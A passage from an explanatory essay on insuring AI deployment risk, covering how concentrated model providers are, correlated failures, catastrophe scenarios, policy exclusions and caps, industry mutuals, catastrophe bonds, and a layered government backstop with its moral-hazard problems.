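Two surveys by investment firms agree with Trout and colleagues' figure of more than 80 percent for the three biggest providers. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They estimate that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, for a total of 88 percent.

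The other survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of their spending at about 56 percent. The officers expected the three providers to have a combined share of 89 percent in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

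The surveys give similar totals but differ on the leading provider. If each of the 10,000 deployers used only one provider, and each provider's share of deployers matched its share of spending, a defect at OpenAI would reach 2,700 deployers by the first estimate and 5,600 by the second.

Many businesses use more than one AI provider. a16z cites data on about 1,000 companies in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 percent used both. A second provider helps in an outage because a company can switch its agent to the other provider's model. It doesn't help with false answers until someone notices them. A company that uses one model for bookings and another for refunds is exposed to defects in both.

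Different providers' models can also fail together. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn of this in research reported by Rosanes (2026) in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. Trout and colleagues list several possible causes, including poisoned training data, attacks that work on every model, and flaws in the software that connects agents to their tools. Three cloud companies also supply about 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on.

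A credit insurer can add up its limits on the hotel chain across all the chain's suppliers and cap the total at an amount it can afford to lose. An AI insurer could set a similar ceiling for each model provider. If the ceiling were $2 billion and 40 percent of policyholders used the same provider, the insurer could cover only 5,000 deployers for $1 million each, because 2,000 of them would use that provider.

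It would also need to know who uses which model, and for what. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers.

### What would a catastrophe cost?

Insurers estimate rare disasters by working through scenarios. Laux and colleagues sort AI events into six families: legal problems with a model's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, attacks that use or target AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. They consider the last family among the most likely to affect many companies at once. Their list helps an insurer check which of its policies might pay out, but it doesn't include probabilities or loss estimates.

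Trout and colleagues want scenarios that define the event precisely and estimate the losses in the worst year in 100 or 250, as Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers have done for cyberattacks. A simple version might assume that 40 percent of the 10,000 deployers use the affected provider, half of those run the faulty version, and a fifth of those use it for work where the fault matters. That would produce 400 losses totaling $400 million. If each of the three shares is 1.5 times as large as assumed, the total is $1.35 billion.

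Insurers have sometimes priced the risk of disaster well with little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put the figure at one in 20,000. But the insurers could send engineers to inspect a small number of plants, and reactor designs don't change every few months, as AI models do.

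### Can the model providers pay?

If a provider's model causes thousands of losses, the provider's own insurance will cover very little of the total. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would come to $30,000 for each of 10,000 deployers that had lost $1 million. CSIS contrasts the $300 million with the billions in property cover that a single large company can buy. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Aon has since repeated the warning about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

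OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, the parent still bears the whole loss. Trout adds that a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its owner.

### Should policies exclude the provider's failures?

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with the model provider, which would include outages, widespread defects and falsehoods from the model itself. If the exclusion worked perfectly, the insurer in the opening example would never face the $10 billion year.

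It would also exclude many ordinary claims. The policy would pay if the travel company's agent misstated a refund rule because the company gave it an old document, but not if the model made the rule up, even if no other deployer had the same problem. The company would lose cover for the part of the risk it controls least, since it can correct its documents but can't repair the model.

Many losses have both causes. For example, the model outputs a made-up rule, and the travel company has no filter to catch it. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and rerunning the customer's question on the bare model may not show whether it does. If the model gives the false answer once in 500 attempts, an investigator who asks 100 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. The provider may also have retired that version of the model. Trout and colleagues concede that the exclusion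 is effectively unenforceable without detailed logs.

The QBE and Atradius policies don't exclude defaults caused by a recession. If they did, sellers would lose their cover when they needed it most, and would have to argue over why each buyer had failed. Credit insurers instead cap each policy's yearly payments and cut their limits as conditions worsen.

An insurer of AI could do something similar by capping what it pays for any one defect across all its policies. With a cap of $500 million, it could pay 200 claims of $1 million in full. If all 10,000 deployers claimed, each would get $50,000. The travel company would still have full cover for isolated failures, including those that start in the model. But it might have to wait for its money after a widespread failure, because the insurer couldn't calculate each deployer's share until it knew the number of claims.

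The policy would also have to define what counts as one defect. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The same question can arise within a single AI policy. Suppose the travel company has a $10,000 deductible per loss, and its agent gives 300 customers the same wrong advice, costing $5,000 each. The insurer pays $1.49 million if this counts as one $1.5 million loss, but nothing if it counts as 300 losses, because each is below the deductible. Trout and colleagues suggest settling in advance whether similar false statements from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

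### Who else could bear the largest losses?

Trout wants the AI companies to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. Each company would pay according to its risk and level of activity, and the mutual would inspect its members and fund safety research. American nuclear operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If the AI companies refused, the government could make them buy catastrophe cover and require insurers to offer it through a joint pool.

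A mutual with three big members can't spread risk very well. Trout accepts that pooling does little for rare disasters and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring. Members would have good reason to watch one another if each had to contribute up to $3.5 billion after a disaster, for a total of up to $10.5 billion. But they might be unable to pay if the same disaster frightened off their investors. They are also competitors, so they may be reluctant to let a shared insurer examine their unreleased models.

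Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds and place the money in a trust. If a disaster happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims; otherwise, the investors get it back with generous interest. Because investors pay up front, there is no risk that they will be unable to pay after a disaster. But this money is expensive, and catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors know much less about an AI model than its provider does, so they would probably demand a high return or stay away.

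Trout and colleagues and CSIS would both have the government cover losses beyond what these sources can pay. They prefer the layered American nuclear scheme to the terrorism program that Congress created in 2002, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy. In a $10 billion AI disaster, for example, private insurers might pay the first $500 million, the model providers together the next $5 billion, and the government the last $4.5 billion. If the government estimates that the disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, a fair charge for its share is $45 million a year. If the true chance is 5 percent, the charge should be $225 million, and taxpayers are subsidizing the industry by $180 million a year.

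Copying the nuclear law wouldn't be enough. CSIS notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. The law would have to define an AI catastrophe and specify who declares one. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

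The state reinsurance of credit insurers in 2020 was simpler than an AI backstop would be. It supported an existing market for a limited time, against a pandemic that neither the insurers nor the buyers had caused, and the government could reduce claims through its other support for the economy. An AI backstop would probably have to last for decades, and its cost would depend partly on how carefully the companies it protects build and test their models. It might still be useful to require insurers of AI to keep their cover in place for a time after a disaster, as Britain did with credit limits in 2020.

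### Does public support make companies careless?

The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard. A provider that expects the government to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one, and its insurers have less reason to check its precautions. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program has had this effect.

They reply that the government already protects AI companies without charging them, because it can't credibly promise to do nothing after a disaster. An explicit backstop would let the government charge premiums and require safety measures in return.

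Bankruptcy also limits what a provider can lose. Suppose a provider worth $50 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster, and a $400 million precaution would cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution prevents an expected $1 billion of harm but saves the owners only $250 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They have a financial reason to skip it even without a government backstop. A backstop that covered only damage above $50 billion wouldn't change their calculation, but one that started at the first dollar would remove even the $250 million incentive.

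This favors putting the government's money last, but the layers below it must be large. If the providers' mutual paid only the first $5 billion and the government paid the rest, the owners would bear much less than the $50 billion they now stand to lose. Their incentive would then depend mostly on how strictly the mutual and the government enforced safety rules. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. But the plants also had a federal regulator, so the record doesn't show how well insurers would do without one.

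The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special treatment. They argue that worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that if they are right, the government backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can make companies less careful even in years when nobody claims on it. CSIS's other suggestion, that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for loss data before authorizing it, handles this problem better. Without those data, nobody can say where the government's layer should begin or what to charge for it.
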